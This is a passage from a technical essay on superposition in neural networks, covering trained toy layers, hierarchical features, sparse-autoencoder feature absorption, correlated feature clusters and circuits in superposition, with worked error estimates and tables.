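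The experiment also put little pressure on the model to share neurons for these facts, since it had about 50,000 neurons for 1,500 athletes. But the same neurons store many other facts, so the true load is unknown. Later work has been more successful at building layers that store facts than at finding the mechanism in a trained language model. Garcia and colleagues' one-hidden-layer network comes close to the counting bound, but each fact has a single key vector, so the network doesn't have to combine two names first. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* finds that most of the information is in the learned subject vectors and the MLP only selects from it. Pythia may store facts in both its MLP layers and its embeddings, since the sport can be partly read from the last name's embedding, the vector the model starts from for that token.

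### What small trained layers learn

Small networks trained on artificial tasks are easier to analyze. Most experiments on computation in superposition choose the active features at random, so they don't test whether training exploits exclusive groups. They do show whether a trained layer shares neurons the way the constructions do.

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a layer to compute every pairwise AND of 100 features, with exactly three on at a time. The network usually had 1,000 neurons, and each input and output had its own number. Since most pairs have neither feature on for any given input, he weighted the training loss so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two features on counted equally.

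Each neuron the network learned had only two input weights, one positive and one negative, assigned to the features seemingly at random. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. Any pair of features therefore sorts the neurons into four classes. Both features have the positive weight in class A and the negative weight in class C, while B1 and B2 have one of each. If each letter stands for the average activation of its class, then with a small bias of 0.05, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, before interference from the third active feature. The signs match those in the signed read for birthplaces and occupations, so the trained layer learned the dense version of the construction, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

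The network kept this solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own. Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which favors spreading a computation over many small weights. When ten or more features were on, the network often did not compute the ANDs and instead output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features, a linear function that needs no neurons.

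Newgas estimates that the variance of a read is of order k²/d for the dense layer and k/(√d log² m) for Hänni and colleagues' sparse one, so the dense layer has lower variance when k is small compared with √d/log² m. This comparison isn't very informative about networks of the size he trained, because the two designs only differ clearly in much wider layers. Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to a neuron with probability log² m/√d, which is 0.67 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons, so their layer isn't sparse at that size either.

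The evidence that trained layers compute in superposition was weaker for another toy model, by Braun and colleagues (2025). It has 50 neurons and appears to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs that are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. Computing 50 of these functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, and the model did better. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the architecture. The model passed its inputs through random directions that overlapped slightly, so the targets included a small mixture of other inputs. They rewrote the task as ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the matrix that does the mixing, and varied M:

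- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- With a random M, the loss fell as M got larger, up to a point.
- A network trained with mixing went back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without it.

The neurons had mostly learned the 50 strongest directions of the mixing matrix. While reproducing the original model, Bhagat and colleagues also tried inputs with exactly one active feature, so that all the features formed a single exclusive group. The model behaved much as it did when each feature was on in at most 1% of inputs. The lemma doesn't make this task trivial, because the inputs can be negative and ReLU isn't linear on the points −1, 0 and 1.

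Changing the training loss was enough to get a different solution. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained the same 50 neurons on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring half the features raises the loss a lot. The network trained on squared error still computed 50 functions and ignored the rest, while the one trained on the fourth power handled all 100 about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution with 50 perfect functions. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave this kind of solution.

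Each feature in the trained network turned on a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of ten to twelve features. Roughly the same neurons that encoded a feature also produced its output. To test whether the sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. This made the second feature the network's strongest output for every pair of features with sets of equal size. Hand-designed sets with small overlaps did almost as well as the learned ones. The best had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 times for sets drawn at random without reducing the overlaps.

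This resembles the random neuron sets in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit, but the task here is to compute a ReLU of single inputs, not an AND of two. Adler and Shavit report that later work also found their output channels in small networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which reviews the dispute over the 50-neuron model, accepts both that the original training mostly exploited the mixing term and that the fourth-power loss produces genuine computation in superposition. The overlaps between neuron sets matter because about two features were on at once, and any two could be on together. If the features came in groups in which only one could be on at a time, members of the same group could share more neurons without interfering with each other, but none of these experiments tested whether training would find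 this arrangement.

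## Parent and child features

Mutually exclusive features such as "dog" and "bird" often share a parent, in this case "animal". This nesting makes functions of the features easier for a layer to compute, but it also increases interference, because whenever a child is active, all its ancestors are active too.

### Functions of nested features

The features "animal" and "dog" can both be off or both be on, or "animal" can be on alone. If A and D are their values (0 or 1), their AND is D, their OR is A, and "an animal but not a dog" is A − D. All eight yes/no functions of the pair can be written as a weighted sum of A and D plus a constant, so none of them requires a neuron.

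By the affine-independence lemma, the same is true of a whole tree in which only one path is on at a time, because the path to any feature is its parent's path plus one more feature. Each feature's weight is the function's value when the path ends at that feature, minus the value when it ends at the parent. For "can fly", the weight is 0 for "animal", +1 for "bird" and −1 for "penguin". A robin turns on "animal" and "bird" and scores 1, while a penguin turns on all three features and scores 0.

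This stops working when siblings can be on together. In a photograph that may show a dog, a cat, both or neither, the "animal" feature doesn't help compute "dog and cat", so that AND needs a neuron, as it would for any free pair. ANDs between features from different trees also need neurons.

### How depth adds active features

Suppose a feature tree has four levels below the root, each parent has ten children, and one leaf is on at a time. The tree has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 features besides the root, and four of them are on for every input.

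If each feature has its own random direction, interference is about √(4/d), so keeping it at 0.1 takes 400 dimensions. If only the leaves have directions, only one is active at a time, and 100 dimensions are enough to read them. But a parent then has to be read by summing over the leaves below it. For a top-level feature, that sum includes 1,000 overlaps, so the interference is about √(1,000/d), and keeping it at 0.1 would take 100,000 dimensions, ten times as many as giving each leaf its own neuron. The next layer could instead threshold each leaf before adding, but that takes 10,000 neurons.

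Leaf codes work better if each is the sum of the four directions on its path. Parents are then readable at width 400 again, but the activation vectors are identical to those when every feature has its own direction. One can describe this layer as holding either 11,110 features with four on at once, or 10,000 features with one on at once and an overlap of about 3/4 between siblings.

Thresholds allow a much narrower layout, in which ten neurons per level record which branch the path takes there, for 40 neurons in total. To read a feature at level j, the next layer averages the j neurons on its path. The average is 1 if the feature is on and at most (j − 1)/j if it is off.

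| Layout | Width to read the leaves | Width to read a top-level parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random direction per feature | 400 | 400 |
| One random direction per leaf, parents read as sums | 100 | 100,000 |
| One neuron per leaf, parents read as sums | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten neurons per level, read with thresholds | 40 | 10 |

With random directions, the required width grows with k log m. Both k and log m are roughly proportional to the tree's depth, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the width, while the information needed to name a leaf only doubles. Some of the extra interference is harmless. If "animal" and "dog" have a positive overlap c, the read for "dog" is 1 + c when a dog is present and c for any other animal, so the gap is still 1. A negative overlap shrinks the gap between the reads for a dog and for no animal, as in the triangle of the first section.

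### What counts as a feature

The parents in this tree are sums of their leaves, so including them in a feature count seems to overstate what the layer holds. There is also no natural place to stop counting, because any set of leaves defines a feature, such as "animals whose names start with D", and 10,000 leaves have 2^10,000 subsets.

Joint entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which features are on, avoids this problem. If all leaves are equally likely, the tree has an entropy of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whether or not one counts the parents. Adding up the entropies of all 11,110 features as if they were independent gives 38.9 bits. The same sum for the leaves alone is 14.7 bits, so most of the excess over 13.3 bits comes from counting parents.

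But entropy doesn't measure how easily later layers can use the information. The layer with 100 dimensions and random leaf directions has the full 13.3 bits, yet no later neuron can get a clean value for "animal" by adding up its reads of the leaves. A parent direction also saves weights. If 40 of 1,000 kinds of bird can't fly, a later neuron that detects flying birds needs 41 nonzero weights when it can read "bird", and 960 when it can only read the kinds. The neuron that reads "bird" can also treat a new kind of bird correctly if "bird" turns on for that kind.

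Shi and colleagues measure superposition by the number of features that can be read back per dimension, for a fixed type of decoder, distribution of feature values and permitted error. Under this measure, a parent counts as a feature if the decoder can read it. The measure doesn't determine which of the possible groupings to consider as candidates. The most defensible choice is probably those that later layers use, which have to be identified empirically in a real model.

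### Hierarchies in language models

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for parent and child features in the unembedding layer, the last step of a language model, where each token has a vector that determines its probability. They require that adding the vector for "animal" to the model's activations makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They prove that if such vectors exist, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". A child's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it, much like the leaf codes built from paths. They also prove that the members of a natural category form a simplex, so their vectors are affinely independent and any function of the category is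 linear.

To test this, they took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The projections of the other 30% onto that vector were close to 1, and those of random words were close to 0. Adding the "plant to animal" direction raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, though individual pairs did change (the standard deviation was 1.2).

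The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and simplices would appear anyway. Park and colleagues first apply a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in all directions and makes most tokens nearly orthogonal. With six tokens in six dimensions, whitening can make them exactly orthogonal. One can then invent a meaningless category "blegg" containing a, b and c, with a child that contains only a. The parent's vector, the average (a + b + c)/3, has an inner product of 1/3 with both a and itself, so it is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent. (The post uses the sum, which gives −2 instead of 0, but the average fits Park and colleagues' definition.) The post found the same geometry for five categories of random objects, and for animal categories with an untrained unembedding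 matrix.

This seems right about the pictures of right angles and simplices, which are weak evidence of learned structure on their own. It doesn't explain the held-out words, whose projections onto their concept's direction were close to 0 when Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors. Shuffling left the right angles intact at first, because a child's words are a subset of its parent's. When they estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, the right angles remained in the real model and disappeared in the shuffled one. So there is decent evidence that parents have readable directions in Gemma's last layer, and somewhat weaker evidence for the exact right angles.

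Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler cause. Words that are closer in the WordNet tree appear near each other in text more often, and this association falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. Under this assumption, they prove that the main directions of variation in word embeddings separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec, a simple embedding method trained on co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Since word2vec with d dimensions keeps only the d strongest directions, a narrow embedding would lose the difference between "daisy" and "poppy" before the difference between plants and animals. It would therefore favor parent features whether or not a later layer uses them.

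All of this concerns single tokens in the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a hierarchy such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", and aims to study such cases in the middle layers.

### Feature absorption

Estimates of how many features a model has mostly come from sparse autoencoders, which don't need a list of concepts in advance. Training keeps the number of active latents (the autoencoder's units) low, and nested features make this easier because one latent can represent both a child feature and its parent.

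In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features whose directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was on 25% of the time and the other three were each on 5% of the time. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features (the child) could be on only if the common feature (the parent) was also on, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was on, and the child's latent learned the sum of both directions. They call this feature absorption.

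The reconstruction is still perfect, but the parent and child together use 0.25 latents per input on average instead of 0.30. This works because the autoencoder can compute "parent without child" in one step, as a subtraction. In the four-level tree, a dictionary without absorption has four latents on per input, while a fully absorbed one has only the leaf's latent on.

The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder for layer 3 had a latent that fired on tokens starting with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Turning off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but this effect disappeared after Chanin and colleagues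 removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders it tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Its measure is probably an underestimate, because it only counts cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes its place. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17, where the first-letter information has already moved to another token.

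### Matryoshka autoencoders and later tests

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained the first latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. For Gemma-2-2B they used 65,536 latents, with nested groups of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the parent latent has to fire on "short" too, or that group's reconstruction gets worse.

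| With 40 latents on per token | Standard (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The result shows that absorption comes largely from the training objective. It is weaker evidence about whether the model itself has these parents, because the nested groups favor general features by design. The first-letter task is also narrow, since its 26 parents are all about spelling, but work such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses it to measure absorption.

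Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite case, in which one latent for the family replaces the latents for its children. Suppose k children are on, each contributes a part of size α that the shared direction misses, and the training loss adds a penalty of λ for every active latent. Separate latents for the children add kλ to the loss and leave no error. A single family latent adds λ and leaves an error of kα², so it gives a lower total loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two children on and 0.28 with ten. With only one child on, the family latent always gives a higher loss. Mutually exclusive siblings should therefore keep their own latents and absorb the parent, while a family latent can replace the latents of siblings that often occur together.

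In real autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues compare the directions of parents and children across WordNet families. They fix their statistic on one set of families before testing it on others, and use families with randomized siblings as a control. This control addresses the same concern as the nonsense categories in the forum post.

### What absorption does to feature counts

The figure of about twelve million features for Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder, so it is a count of latents. Absorption and its relatives distort such counts in both directions:

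- A parent that splits completely into its children has no latent left, so the count misses it.
- Latents can merge features that occur together, like "red" and "triangle". Ten colors and ten shapes are 20 features but can fill 100 latents.
- Larger autoencoders partly repeat smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when the number of latents doubles, only a third of those in the larger autoencoder represent new concepts. If every doubling went this way, at most about two thirds of the latents in a very large autoencoder would be distinct concepts.

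The number of active latents also underestimates k, the number of active features. An autoencoder with 40 active latents per token may be describing a layer with many more than 40 active features, because each latent can stand for a whole path. Using k = 40 in the √(k/d) rule would then be wrong both because k is too low and because absorbed latents don't point in random directions. If parent and child directions are at right angles and equally long, two sibling latents that have both absorbed their parent have a cosine similarity of 1/2.

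Replacing "animal" and "dog" with "animal but not dog" and "dog" doesn't change the joint entropy, because each pair can be computed exactly from the other. Both descriptions therefore need the same number of bits. Entropy is hard to estimate for a real model, however, because it depends on how often combinations of features occur.

Absorption also turns a nested pair into an exclusive one, since "animal but not dog" and "dog" are never on together. A group of latents that never fire together may therefore be a real category, or a parent and children that the autoencoder has rewritten. Firing patterns alone can't distinguish the two, but the latents' directions might. In Chanin and colleagues' small example, the child's latent detected only the child but wrote the parent's direction as well, a mismatch that wouldn't arise if the two features were simply exclusive. They suggest using such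 mismatches to recover hierarchies, but caution that a mismatch can have other causes.

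## Clusters of features that fire together

Nesting raises the number of active features by a steady amount. Looser clusters, such as the words in a Christmas article, make the number vary, so most inputs activate few of the features and an occasional input activates many. Interference grows with the number of active features, so errors concentrate on those occasional inputs, even if the average number of active features is the same as for independent features.

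### How much the active count varies

Suppose a layer has 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 features with random directions, and each feature is on in 0.2% of inputs. On average 20 features are on, however the features are related, because averages simply add up. The spread around that average does depend on the relations. Let K be the number of features on, and let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is on and 0 otherwise, so that K is the sum of the xᵢ. Squaring the deviation of K from its mean gives one term for each feature and two for each pair:

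Var(K) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The first sum is 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998 = 19.96 in every case below, so only the covariances differ.

- If the features are independent, the covariances are zero. The variance is 19.96 and the standard deviation is 4.5.
- If they form 20 groups of 500 and exactly one member of each group is on, there are about 2.5 million pairs inside groups, each with covariance −0.000004. Together these contribute −19.96, the variance is zero, and every input has exactly 20 features on.
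- If they form 100 independent clusters of 100 that fire as one, there are 495,000 pairs inside clusters, each with covariance 0.001996. These add 1,976, for a variance of 1,996 and a standard deviation of 45.

In the clustered case, 82% of inputs activate no cluster, 16% activate one, and the remaining 2% activate two or more. K is therefore either 0 or at least 100, and never equals its mean of 20.

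Much weaker correlations also matter, because each feature has so many partners. If all members of a cluster of c features have correlation ρ with one another, the variance is 1 + (c − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent features. For clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 10.9, and the standard deviation rises from 4.5 to about 15. A correlation of 0.001 between all 10,000 features has nearly the same effect. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in any single pair, but it could easily arise if some texts turn on more features of every sort than others do.

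### The same average interference, many more errors

The average squared interference is 0.01 in all three cases. With random directions, the expected squared interference of a read is the number of active features divided by 2,000, and each case has 20 active features on average.

A threshold responds to large errors, however, not to average squared ones. With 20 features on, the typical interference is √(20/2,000) = 0.10, so a threshold of 1/2 is five standard deviations above zero. The expected number of false positives (inactive features that read as on) is then about 0.003 per input. With 100 features on, the typical interference is 0.22, the threshold is 2.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 125 of the 9,900 inactive features read as on. The interference has a little more than doubled, but the number of false positives has grown by a factor of more than 40,000. About one of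 the 100 active features also reads as off, so more than half the features that read as on are false positives. With two clusters on, there are about 560 false positives.

| Relation among the 10,000 features | Mean number on | Standard deviation | Mean squared interference | Bits to name the active set, on average | False positives per input, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 exclusive groups of 500 | 20 | 0 | 0.01 | 179 | 0.003 |
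| Independent | 20 | 4.5 | 0.01 | 208 | 0.02 |
| 100 clusters of 100 that fire as one | 20 | 45 | 0.01 | 2 | 31 |

Independent features produce several times as many false positives as exclusive groups do, because most of the errors come from inputs that happen to have about 30 features on. Clusters produce by far the most errors, even though their inputs contain by far the least information, about two bits each.

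To bring the noise back to 0.10 on inputs with 100 active features, the layer would need 10,000 dimensions. That is one dimension per feature, so there would be no superposition.

In a layer with only 500 dimensions, a typical input with 20 independent features on would produce around 60 false positives, so the layer would be wrong on almost every input. With clustered features, the same layer is right on 82% of inputs, but those inputs have no features on, so this is only a small advantage.

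*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between average and typical inputs in a model where the number of active features never varies. The paper simulated a layer that reads pairwise ANDs when 1,024 features from an astronomically large dictionary are active. All 4,096 random draws were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per draw was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Many ANDs share each read, so one unusually large read makes them all fail together, and a few extremely rare draws account for most of the average. Clusters also make errors occur together, and they do so on inputs that are not rare.

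### When the cluster is really one feature

Features that always fire together amount to one feature, as in the counting bound, so a layer should represent them with one direction. The 10,000 features in the example then become 100, whose directions can all be at right angles in 2,000 dimensions, and the interference disappears.

The problem therefore arises for features that usually occur together but that the network still has to tell apart. Suppose each cluster fires slightly more often, on 0.222% of inputs, and each member is on with probability 0.9 when its cluster fires. Every feature is still on 0.2% of the time, and two members of a cluster have a correlation of 0.9. With a single direction per cluster, the network would now get about ten of the 100 members wrong whenever the cluster fires. With a separate random direction for each feature, when one cluster fires, about 90 features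 are on and the network produces about 90 false positives.

Nearly all of these false positives belong to other clusters, so a better layout gives each cluster its own neuron, which is on when any of its members is on. All clusters also share another 100 neurons, numbered 1 to 100. Neuron 37 is on when member 37 of any cluster is on. To read "member 37 of the Christmas cluster", the next layer adds the Christmas neuron and neuron 37 and applies a threshold of 1.5. This takes 200 neurons and makes no errors as long as only one cluster fires at a time, however many of its members are on.

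The layout makes the clusters resemble the birthplaces and occupations in the earlier example, and it relies on the same kind of exclusivity, here between clusters. On about 2% of inputs, two or more clusters fire and their members get mixed up. When two fire, around 18 features that should be off read as on, still far fewer than with separate random directions.

Real clusters probably overlap. "December" turns up with carols, snow and year-end accounts, so it doesn't belong to just one cluster, and a text about the company Christmas party may activate several clusters at once. The benefit of a designed layout would shrink as clusters overlap more, but crowded inputs would still fully affect a layer whose directions ignore the clusters.

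### Limits on computing when many features are on

Bursts affect pairwise ANDs more than single features because the number of ANDs that are on grows with the square of K. When K features are on, K(K − 1)/2 pairs are on. The average number of pairs is (Var(K) + μ² − μ)/2, where μ is the mean of K, so it increases with the variance of K. In the example, an input turns on an average of 190 ANDs with exclusive groups, 200 with independent features and about 1,190 with strict clusters.

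A later layer that needs all these outputs has to hold them in its own activations. According to Li and colleagues, if each output has a random direction, a sufficient width is about 8 times the number of active outputs times the natural logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 features, this is about 27,000 dimensions with 20 features on and 700,000 with 100 on. Their formula holds for very large layers, so the ratio between the two widths is more reliable than either width.

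The construction of Adler and Shavit pays even more for crowded inputs. To handle v active features instead of two, they run many copies of their network side by side. For v = 3, the extension works like this:

- Make on the order of log m copies and arrange them in twos. For every two copies, each input feature goes to one or the other at random.
- Each copy computes only the ANDs whose two features it received. If a copy sees three active features, a detector sets its outputs to zero.
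- For any three active features, some copy will very likely contain any given two of them without the third. That copy computes their AND correctly, and the network adds up the results and cuts them off at 1.

When v features are active, a random split isolates a given pair from the other v − 2 with probability 1/2^(v − 1). There must be enough copies for this to happen for every possible set of active features and every pair within it, which gives the factor of order v·2^v·log m in the width. Adler and Shavit note that the network can still be in superposition for v up to order log m', where m' is the number of outputs.

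For 10,000 features and v = 20, the chance of isolating a pair is about one in 524,000, and the network would need roughly 77 million copies, ignoring constants. Using one neuron for each of the 50 million pairs would take fewer neurons. For v = 100, the chance is about one in 6 × 10²⁹. These figures depend on the largest number of features that can be on at once rather than the average, so a rare kind of input with many active features can determine the size of the whole layer.

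Random splitting is unnecessary with exclusive groups. If the 20 active features always come from 20 different groups, one copy for each pair of groups is enough, which takes 190 copies instead of 77 million.

The exponential factor may come from this method rather than from the problem itself. Adler and Shavit's lower bounds use only inputs with two features on, so they don't grow with v, and nobody has proved that a factor of 2^v is necessary. Li and colleagues show that a single layer with random directions can compute every pairwise AND correctly for every set of up to k active features with a width of order k² log m, as long as each AND has its own output unit. Going from 20 to 100 active features multiplies this width by 25, whereas it multiplies the exponential factor by 2⁸⁰.

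### Whole circuits in superposition

In *Circuits in Superposition* (Apollo Research, 2024), Bushnaq and Mendel asked how many small networks, or circuits, fit inside a larger one. Each circuit performs its own task, and only a few are active on any input. To let circuits share neurons, the construction copies every neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies. The averaging lets a circuit tolerate a few copies that are wrong because another active circuit uses the same neurons.

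In its post, Apollo Research estimated that the large network needs on the order of z·T·n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, for T circuits of n parameters each with z of them active. It also required the active circuits to have far fewer neurons in total than the layer, because otherwise they would overwrite one another's copies. It set aside correlations between circuits, which it said might change the best arrangement.

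Some of the mathematics was wrong, because the errors grew too much from layer to layer. A 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changes the construction so that any two circuit neurons share at most one neuron of the large network. Neurons in the same circuit tend to be active together, so the construction in effect treats them as a cluster and has them share none.

The sequel traces the noise through the layers. Let d be the width of the large network and w the width of each circuit:

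- In the first layer, the z active circuits leak into the inactive ones through shared neurons. Each inactive circuit picks up an error of about √(zw/d).
- In the second layer, that error leaks back. Each active circuit shares neurons with many inactive ones and collects their noise, which multiplies it by about √(Tw/d). The result is about √(zTw²/d²), which is the dominant error from then on.
- The noise in active circuits keeps building up with depth. The noise in inactive circuits does not, because ReLUs with no active circuit attached stay at zero and let nothing through.

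Keeping the typical error small therefore requires T to be well below d²/(zw²). Keeping it small for every circuit on every input costs another factor of z, and the limit becomes about d²/(z²w²), up to logarithms. For a layer of 2,000 neurons and circuits of width four, the formulas without their constants and logarithms give:

| Active circuits | Circuits that fit, typical error small | Circuits that fit, every error small |
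| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 12,500 | 625 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 25 |

If each circuit had its own four neurons, 500 circuits would fit without interference. Under the stricter limit, superposition no longer has an advantage once about 22 circuits are active together.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the idea with hand-written weights and fit far fewer circuits than the formulas allow. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle if an on/off indicator is 1, and does nothing if it is 0. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of width four, 250 circuits would fit without sharing neurons, and even 500 were hard to fit. The scaling formula with no constants would allow 62,500 with one circuit active. The method worked while T(w/d)² stayed below 0.004, which at this size means 250 circuits, or no superposition. One of the experimenters expects more room in larger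 networks, but couldn't run those on a laptop.

The main failure was that noise switched on circuits that should have been off. Each indicator passes through a step function that removes small errors, so noise does no harm until it is large enough to cross the step. It then activates another circuit, which produces more noise.

Bursts of active features can cause the same kind of runaway growth in errors. Suppose each layer of a network thresholds its reads at 1/2 and writes every feature that reads as on into the next layer, using new random directions. In the example with 10,000 features and 2,000 dimensions, an input with 20 features on almost always passes through without errors. An input with 100 on has about 224 on in the next layer and about 870 in the one after that, and the true features are soon a small minority. Thresholding between layers normally stops errors from building up,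 but it makes them worse when too many features are on.

### One circuit at a time

If the circuits are mutually exclusive, so that exactly one is active on each input, errors need not arise at all. *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a construction for this case:

- Divide each layer into blocks as wide as one circuit. Assign every circuit its own ordered pair of blocks, say 3 and 8.
- Place the input in block 3, along with labels that identify both blocks.
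- Use the label for block 8 to put a large negative bias on every other block in the next layer, so only block 8 can be active. The weights from block 3 to block 8 carry out the circuit's first step.
- Do the same in reverse, from block 8 back to block 3, for the second step, and keep going back and forth.

Each circuit uses its own pair of blocks, so circuits can share blocks without sharing the weights between them. For example, only one circuit uses the connection from block 3 to block 8. With 2,000 neurons and circuits of width four, a layer has room for about 400 blocks after some neurons are set aside for the labels. That gives about 160,000 pairs, and therefore about 160,000 circuits, all computed without error. The construction needs extra layers to load and unload the inputs, so it comes close to the limit set by the number of parameters only if the circuits are deep.

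A commenter pointed out a loophole in the setup, and the post's author agreed. The input could encode the circuit's weights in binary, and the network could then be a general-purpose emulator that stores no circuits. Requiring circuits to be very deep compared with the network's width partly closes the loophole. The tests were also limited to one-layer circuits in an earlier version of the design.

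The trick fails as soon as two circuits are active. If one uses blocks 3 and 8 and another uses blocks 5 and 9, the labels have to leave both 8 and 9 open. Block 3 then also writes into block 9 through a third circuit's weights, and this error is as large as the signal. The author says the construction doesn't directly extend to several active circuits.

A network whose circuits fire in bursts, with none active on 99% of inputs and 100 active on the rest, has one active circuit on average, just like the exclusive network. By the formulas, the exclusive network could hold 250,000 circuits. The bursting network would do better to give each of 500 circuits its own neurons if it has to be right on every input. Allowing it errors on 1% of inputs would not help, because it has something to compute on only 1% of inputs.

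## How trained networks arrange correlated features

The error rates given so far for clusters assume random feature directions or a layout designed by hand. Training instead fits the directions to the inputs the network receives. Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiments on this in 2022, using very small networks.

### Pairs of features in two dimensions

Their network multiplies the feature values by a weight matrix W to get d activations. It then multiplies these by the transpose of W to get one read per feature, adds a bias to each read and applies a ReLU. The weights are tied, so each feature has a single direction for both writing and reading. Training minimizes the squared difference between outputs and inputs.

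Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. For a correlated set, one random draw decides whether the whole set is on, and if so, each feature gets its own value. For an anticorrelated set, one random draw also decides whether the set is on, but only one randomly chosen feature gets a value, so the features are mutually exclusive. The experiments did not include looser correlations, such as the one between "Christmas" and "December".

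With two sets of two features in two dimensions, training put correlated partners at right angles and exclusive partners in opposite directions. Both arrangements reduce errors. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are always on together, as are B₁ and B₂, and each pair is on in 10% of inputs. Training puts A₁ and A₂ on separate axes, with the B features pointing the opposite way along the same axes. When only the A pair is on, the reads for B₁ and B₂ are negative and the ReLU removes them. Errors occur only when both pairs are on, which is 1% of inputs. If A₁ were opposite A₂ and B₁ opposite B₂, partners would cancel whenever their pair was on, causing errors on 19% of inputs. Exclusive features can point in opposite directions without causing errors, as in the earlier layout with two features in one neuron.

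Three correlated pairs of features don't fit at right angles in two dimensions, so training placed partners side by side, and the six directions formed a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form a hexagon, because each feature would raise the readouts of both its neighbors by half its value. When partners fire together, their effects on the features on either side of the pair have opposite signs, so those readouts change by only half the difference between the partners' values.

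A larger network, with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, kept the members of each set nearly at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis and suggest that a layer might show almost no superposition on a narrow enough range of inputs. In the earlier example of 100 clusters of 100 features in 2,000 dimensions, right angles within each cluster would correct only the one active feature that reads as off during a burst. If the clusters were otherwise oriented at random, the roughly 125 false positives would remain, because they come from features in other clusters. Placing clusters opposite each other, as in the small network, would remove the false positives for at most 40 of the 100 clusters.

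### When partners merge

If a network has room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it stores their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most, does the same. The sum is much more valuable than the difference. For two features that always fire together with independent random strengths, the difference accounts for only an eighth of their total squared size.

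Elhage and colleagues varied how often the three pairs were on and watched them merge:

| Share of inputs on which a given pair is on (approximate) | What the network learned |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 5% | A hexagon, with no pair merged |
| 5% to 15% | One pair merged |
| 15% to 20% | Two pairs merged |
| 25% to 50% | All three merged |
| Above 50% | The solution closest to PCA |

Merging causes a small error whenever a pair is on, whereas the hexagon's larger errors occur only when two pairs are on at once. Having two pairs on at once becomes relatively more common as features get denser, which probably explains the order of the table.

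### Ten thousand words of Wikipedia

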